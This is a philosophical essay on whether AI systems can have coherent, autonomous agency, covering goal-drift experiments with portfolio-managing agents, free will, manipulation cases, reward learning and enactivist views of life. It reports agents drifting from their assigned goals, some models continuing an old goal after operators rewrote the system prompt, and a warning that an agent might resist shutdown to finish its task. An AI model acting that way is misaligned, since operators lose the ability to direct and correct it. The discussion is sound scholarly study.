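An agent's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it pursues over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to a model, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the companies' carbon emissions. The agent then received news and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never instructed it to switch.

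Arike and colleagues measured an agent's drift from its assigned goal as the fall, under pressure, in the share of its budget that went to that goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget toward the goal without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models. It was much lower when the prompt told the agent to ignore everything else.

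Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation for 30 steps with an emphatic prompt, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, even though both had kept to the goal when starting from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the tests. The record of past actions, which can hold a plan together in the way Bratman describes, can therefore also pass on a plan that goes against the agent's instructions.

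In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the agent's goal from pursuing profit to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit. Which models look more coherent depends on which goal we treat as the end goal. If it is profit, the models that kept pursuing it look more coherent, but if an agent's lasting aim is to do what its system prompt asks, the models that switched were coherent throughout, and the others may only have been copying their own earlier trades.

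Drift does not always get worse with time. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that in long conversations it levelled off, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. But when models fail, their failures do become less consistent as they work for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

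error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes. Its "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model with an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 25%. A more accurate model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 60%. On scientific questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

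Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence against a stable hidden aim, but weaker evidence against a stable aim of any kind, because an agent that tries a different faulty repair on each run may still be trying to fix the same program every time. All these experiments used models older than the ones companies now run as agents, and the difference between the 2025 and 2026 portfolio results suggests that such findings can quickly become outdated.

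### Where the agent's boundary lies

When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to defeat the other. This doesn't make the program incoherent, because there are two players. Similarly, if one network helps a tenant write a complaint and helps the landlord rebut it, this counts as self-undermining only if a single agent does both. We therefore cannot apply Shea's requirement until we know what counts as a single agent.

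In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made by whoever is asking. They use four conditions, based largely on work by Xabier Barandiaran and others. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its actions to pursue them. They argue that a system meets each condition only relative to a "reference frame", a set of commitments about what to count.

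The simplest case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which can be drawn in different places. When a person holds a stick, the stick can count as part of the agent or part of the surroundings. For a robot run by a neural network, the agent could include the whole network or only its last few layers. Kenton and colleagues had noted that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way.

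Abel and colleagues make a more radical argument about goals. Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, since even a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour also fits a reward function that is zero everywhere, because no other behaviour would earn more. Saying that a system really pursues a goal therefore requires a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether ascribing the goal is useful. Abel and colleagues call the choice of such a principle arbitrary.

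One could conclude that agency is unreal and that "agent" is only a convenient description. If the choice of frame is arbitrary, we could pick one loose enough to count a rock as an agent or strict enough to exclude a robot, and no fact about either could show that we had chosen wrongly.

The other answer is that agency is real but belongs to a system only once we have specified which system we mean. Similarly, a passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Likewise, the delivery robot's planning software doesn't move parcels on its own, but the system made up of the software and wheels does.

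This second answer is convincing for the boundary, where a different choice picks out a different system. The comparison with speed is less helpful for goals, because physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of their frames to future work. But a realist can look for evidence of goals inside the system as well as in its behaviour. Engineers can find the 10 and the 6 in the delivery robot's memory, change them, and see whether it turns the other way. Philosophers may still disagree about whether such numbers count as goals, but that dispute is about what agency requires and does not make the robot's workings depend on the observer.

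Coherence may also help us choose between possible boundaries for an agent, a problem that Abel and colleagues leave open. We could count parts as one agent when they share control of the same actions and have some way of settling conflicts between their goals. If we used coherence alone, we would count each of a person's desires as a separate agent, because each desire is more coherent than the person. Requiring shared control prevents this, since a person has to pursue both food and her friends' approval with the same body.

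By this standard, the shuttling robot is one agent that manages its conflicts badly. The network that helps both tenant and landlord differs because nothing weighs the complaint against the rebuttal. This is another reason to identify the agent with a running loop rather than with the network.

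## What would make such agency autonomous

A robot can have coherent aims that all come from its makers. The delivery robot is consistent about parcels because engineers decided what each parcel is worth. Whether such a system could still be autonomous depends on what we mean by "autonomous", which has at least five senses.

| Sense of autonomy | What it requires | What a world model contributes |
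|---|---|---|
| Running without intervention | The system starts and keeps going without help | It can foresee obstacles, so it needs help less often |
| Acting from learning | Its behaviour comes from experience more than from built-in knowledge | The model can itself be something the system has learned |
| Setting end goals | It forms or revises what it pursues for its own sake | Sub-goals, but no end goals |
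| Endorsing its desires | It wants certain desires, and not others, to move it | Predictions of its own future desires, if the model covers the system itself |
| Free choice | It has real alternatives and controls which one it takes | A representation of the alternatives |

### Running alone and learning

Autonomy in Dung's profile of agency covers the first two senses. A system is minimally autonomous if it can set itself in motion, a condition Dung takes from the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, whereas an animal can start moving on its own. This kind of autonomy is easy to add. If the shop's repair agent waits for a message every morning, its owner can add a timer that starts it at eight o'clock. The agent then starts by itself, but it chooses what to do in the same way as before. Minimal autonomy doesn't require a world model either,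 since a thermostat can run unattended for years.

Sven Nyholm has argued that AI systems do not act on their own, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do. He prefers to speak of collaborations between humans and robots. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that a system that waits for prompts may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He adds that some tasks would keep a system active for long periods, such as watching a coastline and responding to threats nobody listed in advance. Being supervised is different from waiting for a prompt, but it doesn't seem to rule out acting either, since a junior surgeon who works under supervision still performs the operation.

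Dung, drawing on Russell and Norvig, describes a higher level of autonomy that requires a system to rely more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. By this standard, MuZero is more autonomous than AlphaZero, because it had to learn its model of the game. Chai and Railton make a similar point about AlphaZero, which became a better player as its developers removed human input, and which found entirely new moves.

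But a designer can also use learning to control a system more tightly. Engineers could train a robot to copy every turn that one employee makes, and all of its behaviour would then be both learned and chosen by the engineers. Dung partly avoids this problem because his second level of autonomy also requires that the system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats gain new preferences during their lives.

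### Why a world model does not supply end goals

In the formula for forward search, all value comes from the reward function, R. The world model only determines how that value spreads back to the actions that lead to it. Suppose we give a second delivery robot the same accurate world model but set the worth of both parcels to 0:

left: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

This robot knows as much about the building as the first one but has no basis for turning either way. If we instead set the parcels' worth to −10 and −6, the two figures become −9 and −4.8. The robot then turns right, using its knowledge of the building to avoid the parcels as best it can.

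The model does supply alternatives and sub-goals. If a parcel is on another floor, the model predicts that calling the lift is a step towards it, so calling the lift gains some value. The two-level robot planner found intermediate states this way that no person had asked for. But the value of a sub-goal depends on the end it serves, so if the customer cancels the order, the lift is no longer worth calling.

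People sometimes give up an ambition because of something they learn. A woman may turn down a promotion when she realises that she would lose most of her friendships by taking it. Her new belief changes what she pursues, but only because she already cares about her friends. A child who tries olives and comes to like them is a better example of someone acquiring a new end. She acquires it by tasting olives, not by predicting something about them. A system that could acquire new ends would need something that changes its ends as tasting changes the child's.

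### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* focuses more on what a person thinks of her desires than on where they come from. According to Pomona College's teaching notes on the article, Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order one. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. Frankfurt's most important notion is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. In his example, a doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition because he wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

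Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts all non-human animals and young children as wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. An unwilling addict, by contrast, doesn't want his craving to determine what he does, and can say that it moves him against his will.

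The delivery robot is a wanton in this sense, and better planning would not change that. When it carried a parcel back and forth, it had two conflicting goals, and its camera input determined which one prevailed. It had no preference about the outcome. If its world model covered its own future weights, it might foresee a change in them and cover its camera so that delivery kept prevailing. That looks more like a second-order volition, but the robot would only be protecting what its present weights favour, as it might protect its battery, without having asked whether delivery ought to move it.

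A language model can write that it approves of a goal, but as with written plans, the words may have no effect on what it does. To find out, experimenters would have to change the notes or internal states that express the approval and see whether the system stopped acting on the goal.

Developers might train a system to have both the desire to help its users and the second-order volition that this desire should move it. Such a system would resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. According to Frankfurt, he takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Yet his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it. The trained system would likewise act on a desire it endorsed but lack the power to have a different will. To have that power, it would need to be able to stop acting on the desire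 if it came to disapprove of it.

### Free choice in a deterministic program

List argues that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people expect. He proposes three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
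3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A state is a difference-making cause if the action would not have happened without it, and if the same state would still have produced the action in similar circumstances. For example, List would not have raised his arm to vote without the intention to vote "yes", and that intention would still have led him to raise it if conditions had been slightly different. The delivery robot passes this test because changing the value it assigns to the left parcel can change which way it turns, while moving the same value to another memory chip does not.

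List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in these terms. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List is a realist. He treats the success of the explanation as evidence that the system has the capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

The second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program, since the program's exact state allows only one next step. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that people can have free will even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Some drop the requirement of alternatives, but List keeps it. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a robot scores turning left and turning right at about 7 each. In one exact state, left scores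 7.2 and right 6.9, so it turns left. In another, left scores 6.8 and right 7.1, so it turns right. The description "about 7 each" fits both states, so under that description either turn is possible. List holds that the possibilities that matter for free will are those at the level of beliefs and goals, where a system can be indeterministic even if its circuits are deterministic.

The solution works less well when the choice is clear. If the figures are 9 and 4.8 and the robot always takes the higher one, a description of its beliefs and goals already implies that it will turn left. List would point out that a predictable agent can still have a choice. He avoids alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he could still order wine. He also argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals presupposes that the agent has options, because otherwise it would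 have nothing to choose between. But then whether a system has alternatives depends on whether we need to explain its behaviour that way, and such explanations are easy to give.

A chess computer, for example, evaluates the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, so it seems to have free will on this test. List replies that we should attribute free will only when describing a system as a choice-making agent is clearly better than describing it otherwise. We can explain a thermostat mechanically, and we can also describe the chess computer as a machine that moves from each position to the next by a fixed rule. But we often cannot explain what people do without mentioning their choices. If an AI system were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible, List would attribute free will to it, as he does to people.

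This excludes the simple cases, but possibly for the wrong reason. List notes in passing that if we need the computer's objective to state the fixed rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. The reply also gives size too much weight. A planner with two figures and a planner with two billion might choose in the same way, yet only the second would be too complex to explain mechanically. If researchers later learned to explain the larger planner's workings, the main evidence of its free will would disappear without any change in the planner. But understanding a network's workings can also support an explanation in terms of choice. When Bush and colleagues looked inside the Sokoban network, the explanation that best predicted its behaviour was that it was following a plan.

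List does not claim that any current system has free will. He holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes probably have free will but not the capacity for moral thought.

### Goals that someone else chose

List's conditions concern how a system chooses, not how it acquired its goals. He argues that requiring control over everything that shaped one's character would rule out free will for people too. An opponent can reply that a machine's case is worse because somebody deliberately gave it its goals. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have devised cases that show the force of this objection, although their target was compatibilism rather than artificial agents.

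*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Pereboom's four cases. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill a man. In the second, they program him in advance to reason this way. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies, and in the fourth he acquires them in the ordinary course of a deterministic world. Plum seems not to be responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

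Two of Mele's cases are even closer to what engineers do. In one, a team of psychologists works overnight to replace the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, with those of a killer. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. In the other, the goddess Diana creates a zygote because she has worked out that it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Many people judge that neither Sally nor Ernie is responsible.

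Training a network from scratch is more like Ernie's case, since there is no earlier agent whose values the engineers erase. Retraining a system that already had values, and could assess them, would be more like Sally's. The difference matters because, on one popular explanation of Sally's case, the psychologists bypassed her capacity to assess and sustain her own values, whereas Ernie's capacities developed normally. On this explanation, a system's first goals could be its own even though someone else chose them, as long as it could later assess them.

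A more general reply is that nobody chooses her first desires. Evolution gave people a liking for sugar and company, and their parents gave them much of the rest. If having unchosen desires prevents a system's goals from being its own, people do not have goals of their own either. Michael McKenna uses this idea to reverse Pereboom's argument. He starts with the fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary person, and argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about him. He then extends that indecision to the first case. Frankfurt goes further and denies that the origin of a person's motives affects how autonomous or free she is.

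John Martin Fischer offers a compromise that is less favorable to the case for machine autonomy. He suggests that manipulated people can be responsible, and that their cases trouble us because these people lack autonomy. If Fischer is right, a designed system might be responsible for what it did without being autonomous.

A designer also, unlike evolution, intends the result and, unlike most parents, can enforce it. Gideon Yaffe develops this point with an example that De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. He compares a prisoner whose captor raises him in a dark room to make him docile with a second person whom misfortune has confined and conditioned in the same way. If the prisoner began to develop differently, his captor would put him back on course, whereas nothing would stop the second person, so the prisoner has fewer lives open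 to him. A company that tests a model throughout training, and retrains it whenever its goals drift from the specification, does much the same as the captor.

De Marco and Cyr raise two difficulties for any view that relies on this continuing control. Sally seems just as unfree if the psychologists die immediately after the operation and can no longer correct anything. And a person who makes a choice without interference still seems responsible for it, even if someone stood ready to intervene. The same goes for machines. Suppose a robot's manufacturer goes bankrupt and nobody can retrain the robot any more. The robot is now free from interference, but it would be strange if its goals had become its own on the day the company closed.

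Continuing control seems to limit a system's independence without settling whether its goals are its own. The designer's original intention also matters less than it might seem. When parents raise a daughter to love music, her love of it is still hers, partly because she could have found music dull and given it up. If a designed system could likewise examine the goals it started with and drop some of them, its designer's intention would be a poor reason to deny that the remaining goals were its own. The goals of a system that could not do this would be no more its own if they had arisen without a designer.

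### Whether a reward function can be revised

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada argues that no system that works by reinforcement learning can revise its goals in the way that matters. Suppose a system's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The system might choose grapes by accident, or because it wrongly expects them to lead to cheese. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because learning means improving by the standard that the reward function sets. If the function favours bad actions, the system cannot knowingly and competently do good ones, and it cannot learn a better function. Sripada concludes that the system is not morally responsible for what it does.

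The argument does not assume determinism, and it does not require people to be responsible for their desires before they can be responsible for their actions. Sripada considers several ways in which a system might escape it:

- A larger world would give the system more to choose from, but the same function would still rank the options.
- Choosing at random some of the time would make the system less predictable without giving it any more say over its goals.
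- A second reward function could select the first, but someone would have to specify the second.
- Engineers could make the goal formal, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let the system work out the details. But they could equally have written "do whatever your selfish interests require", and the system could not reason its way from one to the other.

A subtler reply compares goals with beliefs. People who start with different beliefs can end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, so perhaps systems with different reward functions could also converge. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to the system's estimates of value, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which people judge beliefs, and evidence does not change that standard.

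Most of Sripada's examples concern bad reward functions, and the argument is less convincing for good ones. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On their view, a system that lacked this ability would escape blame, but one whose reward function led it to help people for the right reasons might still deserve credit. An honest person may be unable to cheat a friend knowingly and with a clear head, and we do not think her less honest for it. The conclusion that no reinforcement learner can be responsible for anything therefore depends on the further claim that a fixed standard undermines credit as well as blame.

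It is also unclear how well the argument fits actual systems. It describes a system that has learned perfectly from its reward function. Language-model agents learn much from text before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward function that trained them is usually absent when they work, so what they pursue may differ from what earned reward. V-JEPA 2 has no reward function in this sense, since its goal is a photograph, but like Sripada's system, it cannot question its goal.

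The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, questions whether an agent is trying to obtain the reward signal itself. If it were, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal, yet we regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem. He proposes that reward is evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, just as the light reaching the eye is evidence about distance. A woman who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though she hasn't tasted anything, because thought alone has changed her estimate of its value.

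On this account, an agent can correct early signals that misled it, which Sripada's system cannot do. But more experience will not help if, for example, healthy eating is what is good for the agent and its only evidence of what is good is the taste of sugar. The agent also cannot stop aiming at basic value, so Sripada could make the same argument about that aim. But the aim is much less specific than a preference for cheese, and leaves the agent far more to work out for itself.

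Sripada thinks that people may be reinforcement learners too, and calls this an open empirical question. For example, a boy who enjoys being with his father and watching athletes may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The team is a new source of reward, but it became one through likings he was born with. If people do work this way, the argument applies equally to them and to machines, so it would be a reason to doubt human responsibility, but not to think that artificial systems are less autonomous than people.

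### Choosing tasks and choosing ends

In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton report that people still specify most of the end goals of AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. The systems then form their own sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton do not think agency requires end goals to come from outside, since people and animals revise their end goals as well as their plans, which helps them adapt when circumstances change.

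Some newer systems set their own tasks. Chai and Railton mention "Absolute Zero" systems as a promising way to extend self-directed learning beyond board games. In the original Absolute Zero, from 2025, a language model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, while an ordinary program checks its answers. Training rewards the model for solving puzzles and also for inventing ones of a suitable difficulty. Leaving aside some details, the reward for inventing a puzzle is

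reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

except that a puzzle the model never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves three times out of four earns 0.25, and one it solves once in four earns 0.75. The model therefore learns to invent puzzles that are hard but possible, and no person chooses them.

During training, these puzzles are sub-goals. If the developers changed the formula to reward easy puzzles, the model would learn to invent easy ones. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this would show that it had not been pursuing difficulty for its own sake. The formula plays the same role as the second reward function in Sripada's argument, since it determines the tasks and nothing in the system selects the formula.

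A system trained on a fixed objective could still have goals it pursues for their own sake. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet a man who loves his adopted daughter does not love her as a means of spreading his genes. Training might similarly leave a system with an interest in a certain kind of puzzle that no longer depends on the score. Researchers could test for this by no longer scoring the system, giving it other things to do, and seeing whether it gives up some of them to return to its puzzles. Persistence alone would not be enough evidence, because the system might only be copying its earlier actions, as some models in the portfolio experiments may have done.

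The same question arises with language-model agents in a more ordinary form. If the shop's owner tells her agent to find something worth doing, it may decide to speed up the search page. It has chosen the task, but as a way of doing what she asked. Deployed agents have sometimes taken actions nobody requested, but these too may only be steps towards an end that somebody did request. Chai and Railton warn that an agent might even resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

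A refusal can be better evidence of autonomy than a new task. Chai and Railton point out that at about three or four, children in many cultures begin to resist adults' requests that they think are harmful or unfair. The adults did not want to be disobeyed, so the refusal is some evidence of what the child has come to care about. A language model that refuses a harmful request is usually doing what its developers trained it to do. It would be much harder to say that the model's goals were only its developers' if it refused a request from them on grounds they had not foreseen, and could explain how those grounds followed from something it cared about in other situations too.

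## Whether agency requires life or consciousness

Some biologists and philosophers say that only living things can be agents, so a machine that refused its developers' requests for its own reasons would still not be one. Others say that an agent must be able to feel. These requirements are independent, because a bacterium is alive but probably feels nothing, and a conscious machine, if there could be one, might not be alive.

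### Norms that come from staying alive

The enactive tradition explains minds through the way living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Working in this tradition, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with them. And it must regulate that activity by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody else supplies.

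A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but follow no norm of hers, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the cat is the one acting. Being active does not require spending energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. A woman who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as one who slips, but the diver created the conditions of her fall by jumping.

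Barandiaran and colleagues use metabolism to explain how a norm can be a system's own. The chemical processes in a cell depend on one another, and each would run down if isolated from the rest. Unlike a rock, which persists without doing anything, a cell falls apart if it stops maintaining itself, so some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

They conclude that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. This excludes the delivery robot, MuZero and V-JEPA 2, however accurate their world models are. Engineers assigned the parcels values of 10 and 6, and the robot would be no worse off if it never delivered another parcel.

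### Jaeger's argument

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses similar ideas to argue that AI systems are not agents at all. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent pursues goals that originate within its own organisation.
2. Only a system that manufactures itself has such goals, and the first of them is to go on existing.
3. An algorithm on a digital computer does not manufacture itself. People supply its hardware, its objective and its data.
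4. So an algorithm is not an agent, however well it predicts the world.

Self-manufacture is called autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces the building blocks of proteins and membranes. These assemble only in the right internal conditions, which the proteins and membranes maintain by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. The cell's genes also encode the enzymes that read them, so the cell has nothing like a computer's separation of software from hardware. Jaeger thinks putting an algorithm into a robot does not remove this separation, because someone else has to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

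Jaeger accepts that agency involves prediction. Even a bacterium anticipates the results of its movements, though only in a broad sense that requires no representation. He also accepts that algorithms can contain models of the physical world and select among tasks without human intervention. But he holds that an algorithm's model is "always built with regard to an outside agent's goals", so a better world model would only make the algorithm a better tool.

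Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no precise definition. An organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve anything. An algorithm, he argues, lives in a "small world" where its code and data have already defined every problem. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2023. A language-model agent that spends hours repairing unfamiliar software has to discover which files matter, and nobody lists the possible faults in advance. Jaeger could reply that people still chose the task and decided what would count as a repair, but that would repeat his argument about goals.

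The second premise is the most controversial. One can accept that an agent needs its own norms but deny that those norms must come from self-manufacture.

### Norms that come from habits

On Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk also notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions do not mention being alive. The processes that sustain one another could be habits instead of chemical reactions. For example, a woman who runs every morning with friends stays fit and keeps up the friendships, and both make it easier to run the next day. If she misses a morning, she makes up for it in the evening. The habit has its own standard of success, which may conflict with her health if she runs on an injured knee. A machine with a network of habits like this might be an agent without a metabolism.

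Ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce such a network. Butlin holds that learning from reward gives a system a goal, but the model-free robot keeps assigning a high value to the left turn only as long as an outside reward confirms it. On the enactive view, a learned norm is the system's own only if following it helps sustain the organisation the norm comes from.

### Agents rewarded for internal balance

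A closer candidate is a learner whose reward depends on its own condition. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a framework in which the system has a set point for each internal variable, such as temperature or energy. Its "drive" is its distance from those set points, and its reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive. With two variables and the simplest measure of distance,

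drive = √[(first deviation)² + (second deviation)²]

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose the delivery robot's charge is 3 units too low and its temperature 4 units too high. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. If it adds 3 units of charge and its temperature stays the same, its drive falls to 4, so charging earns a reward of 1. If the charge had already been right, adding 3 units would have raised the drive from 4 to 5 and earned −1. Whether charging is good or bad therefore depends on the robot's state. If the temperature had been right and only the charge too low, charging would have earned 3, so one unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting another.

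The framework includes a proof that maximising this kind of reward is equivalent to minimising the system's deviations from the set points over time, provided the system discounts later rewards. Such a system can learn to prepare for a disturbance. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which a bell warned an artificial animal that cold was coming. At first the animal's temperature kept falling below the set point, but it learned to shiver at the bell, before the cold arrived. A system may also allow a larger deviation for a while if that reduces the total, as when a fever helps a body fight an infection.

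Other simulations make the needs more lifelike. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the agent's internal state changes even when it does nothing, and it cannot act when it is too tired. It has to discover how its "body" responds to its actions, which comes close to learning a world model of itself. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) learned where to find resources and kept its internal levels of them near their set points. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues report that rewarding a fall in drive worked best in their tests, and that adaptive behaviour emerged from low-level control of movement when the agent learned to maintain its internal balance.

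*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot with a simpler form of self-regulation. The robot had to keep its temperature and charge within limits by moving back and forth between two lamps. When its charge fell below half its starting value, the control system registered a need. The robot carried out a task without running low on charge. However, the experimenters simulated both readings, because they might have lost their data if a real battery had run out.

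Jaeger would probably say that none of these systems has a goal of its own, since people chose the set points and thresholds. That reason alone is not enough to show that they lack goals of their own, because no animal chose its normal body temperature either.

More importantly, a wrong set point would affect a robot and an animal differently. If engineers set the preferred charge to zero, a learning robot would earn rewards for draining its battery and could become very good at it. An animal whose body aimed for a fatal temperature would die. The animal's norm depends on what keeps it alive, whereas the norm in these artificial systems depends on a number that engineers can set as they like. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that the shape of the drive function reflects an organism's chances of survival. Engineers could design a robot's drive in the same way, but it would still be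 the engineers who tied its reward to its survival.

Jaeger would also reply that nothing is at stake for the robot. He points out that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting how well it works. A robot with a real battery would have slightly more to lose, but someone could recharge it a year later and it would carry on, whereas an animal that has starved to death cannot be revived.

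Engineers could narrow this gap by building a robot that had to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts, and that lost everything it had learned when its power failed. It would still not make those parts from raw materials, as a cell does. But self-manufacture seems to come in degrees. A man on dialysis depends on a machine he did not make, and he is no less an agent. Jaeger can reply that the rest of the man's body still makes itself, but he would then have to say how much self-manufacture is enough for agency.

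Jaeger directs his argument at programs on digital computers and does not claim that artificial self-manufacture is impossible. Computer scientists have long known how to create self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Jaeger argues that such simulations leave out essential features of organisms, and that a genuine artificial agent would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would require new materials and a new kind of computing, and he expects success to come from a biological laboratory, if it comes at all.

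### Whether the definition settles the question

A critic may object that Jaeger's conclusion merely follows from his definition. If "agency" means what self-manufacturing systems do, a planning program lacks it, but we have learned nothing new about the program. Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance, because we could then not use it to compare the agency of different AI systems. He also finds it implausible that a machine identical to a person in its behaviour and functions would not be an agent. Jaeger could answer that a machine that does not manufacture itself would not be functionally identical to a person. Dung's assumption is also a choice about how to use the word "agency", and he defends it mainly by its usefulness.

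Barandiaran and colleagues give their definition some independent support, since it sorts familiar cases well. But the five cases in their main comparison are a gas in a container, a cell taking in water passively, a person with tremors, a kitten, and a bacterium, none of which is a machine that plans. The cases support requiring an agent to act by norms, but they do not show that a planner's norms cannot be its own. Barandiaran and colleagues present the definition as provisional and do not expect it to fit every legitimate use of the term.

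Human behavior gives us reason to doubt that an agent's norms must serve its survival. A prisoner on hunger strike may die in pursuit of justice, and hardly anyone would deny that the goal was hers. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice as a benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort to carry out. He could reply that only a living being could have come to care about justice. But then life would be a precondition for having goals, not what makes each goal the agent's own, and he would need another argument to show that nothing other than life could fill that role.

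### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neurobiology that its supporters apply to both organisms and machines. It treats action as a way of making the world match preferred predictions. The system has a generative model, which is a set of probabilities with two parts. The first part describes how hidden states of the world produce the system's observations. The second part, a world model, describes how those states change when the system acts. The system also has prior preferences, which assign a high probability to the observations it favours. A dog, for example, would prefer to sense a normal body temperature, and shivering in the cold would bring its temperature back towards normal.

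The system chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which in a common form is

expected free energy = − Σ P(o|a) × ln P*(o) − expected information gain

Here P(o|a) is the predicted probability of observation o after action a, P*(o) is the preferred probability of o, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum covers all possible observations. The first term is large if the action would probably lead to observations the system does not favour. The second term lowers the total for actions that would reduce the system's uncertainty about hidden states.

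Suppose the delivery robot's prior preferences give 0.7 to finding the left-hand parcel, 0.2 to finding the right-hand one and 0.1 to finding nothing. Its generative model contains the usual 0.9 and 0.8 chances of success. If neither turn would tell it anything useful about hidden states, the figures are

left: −(0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.55

right: −(0.8 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) ≈ 1.75

The robot turns left because that figure is lower.

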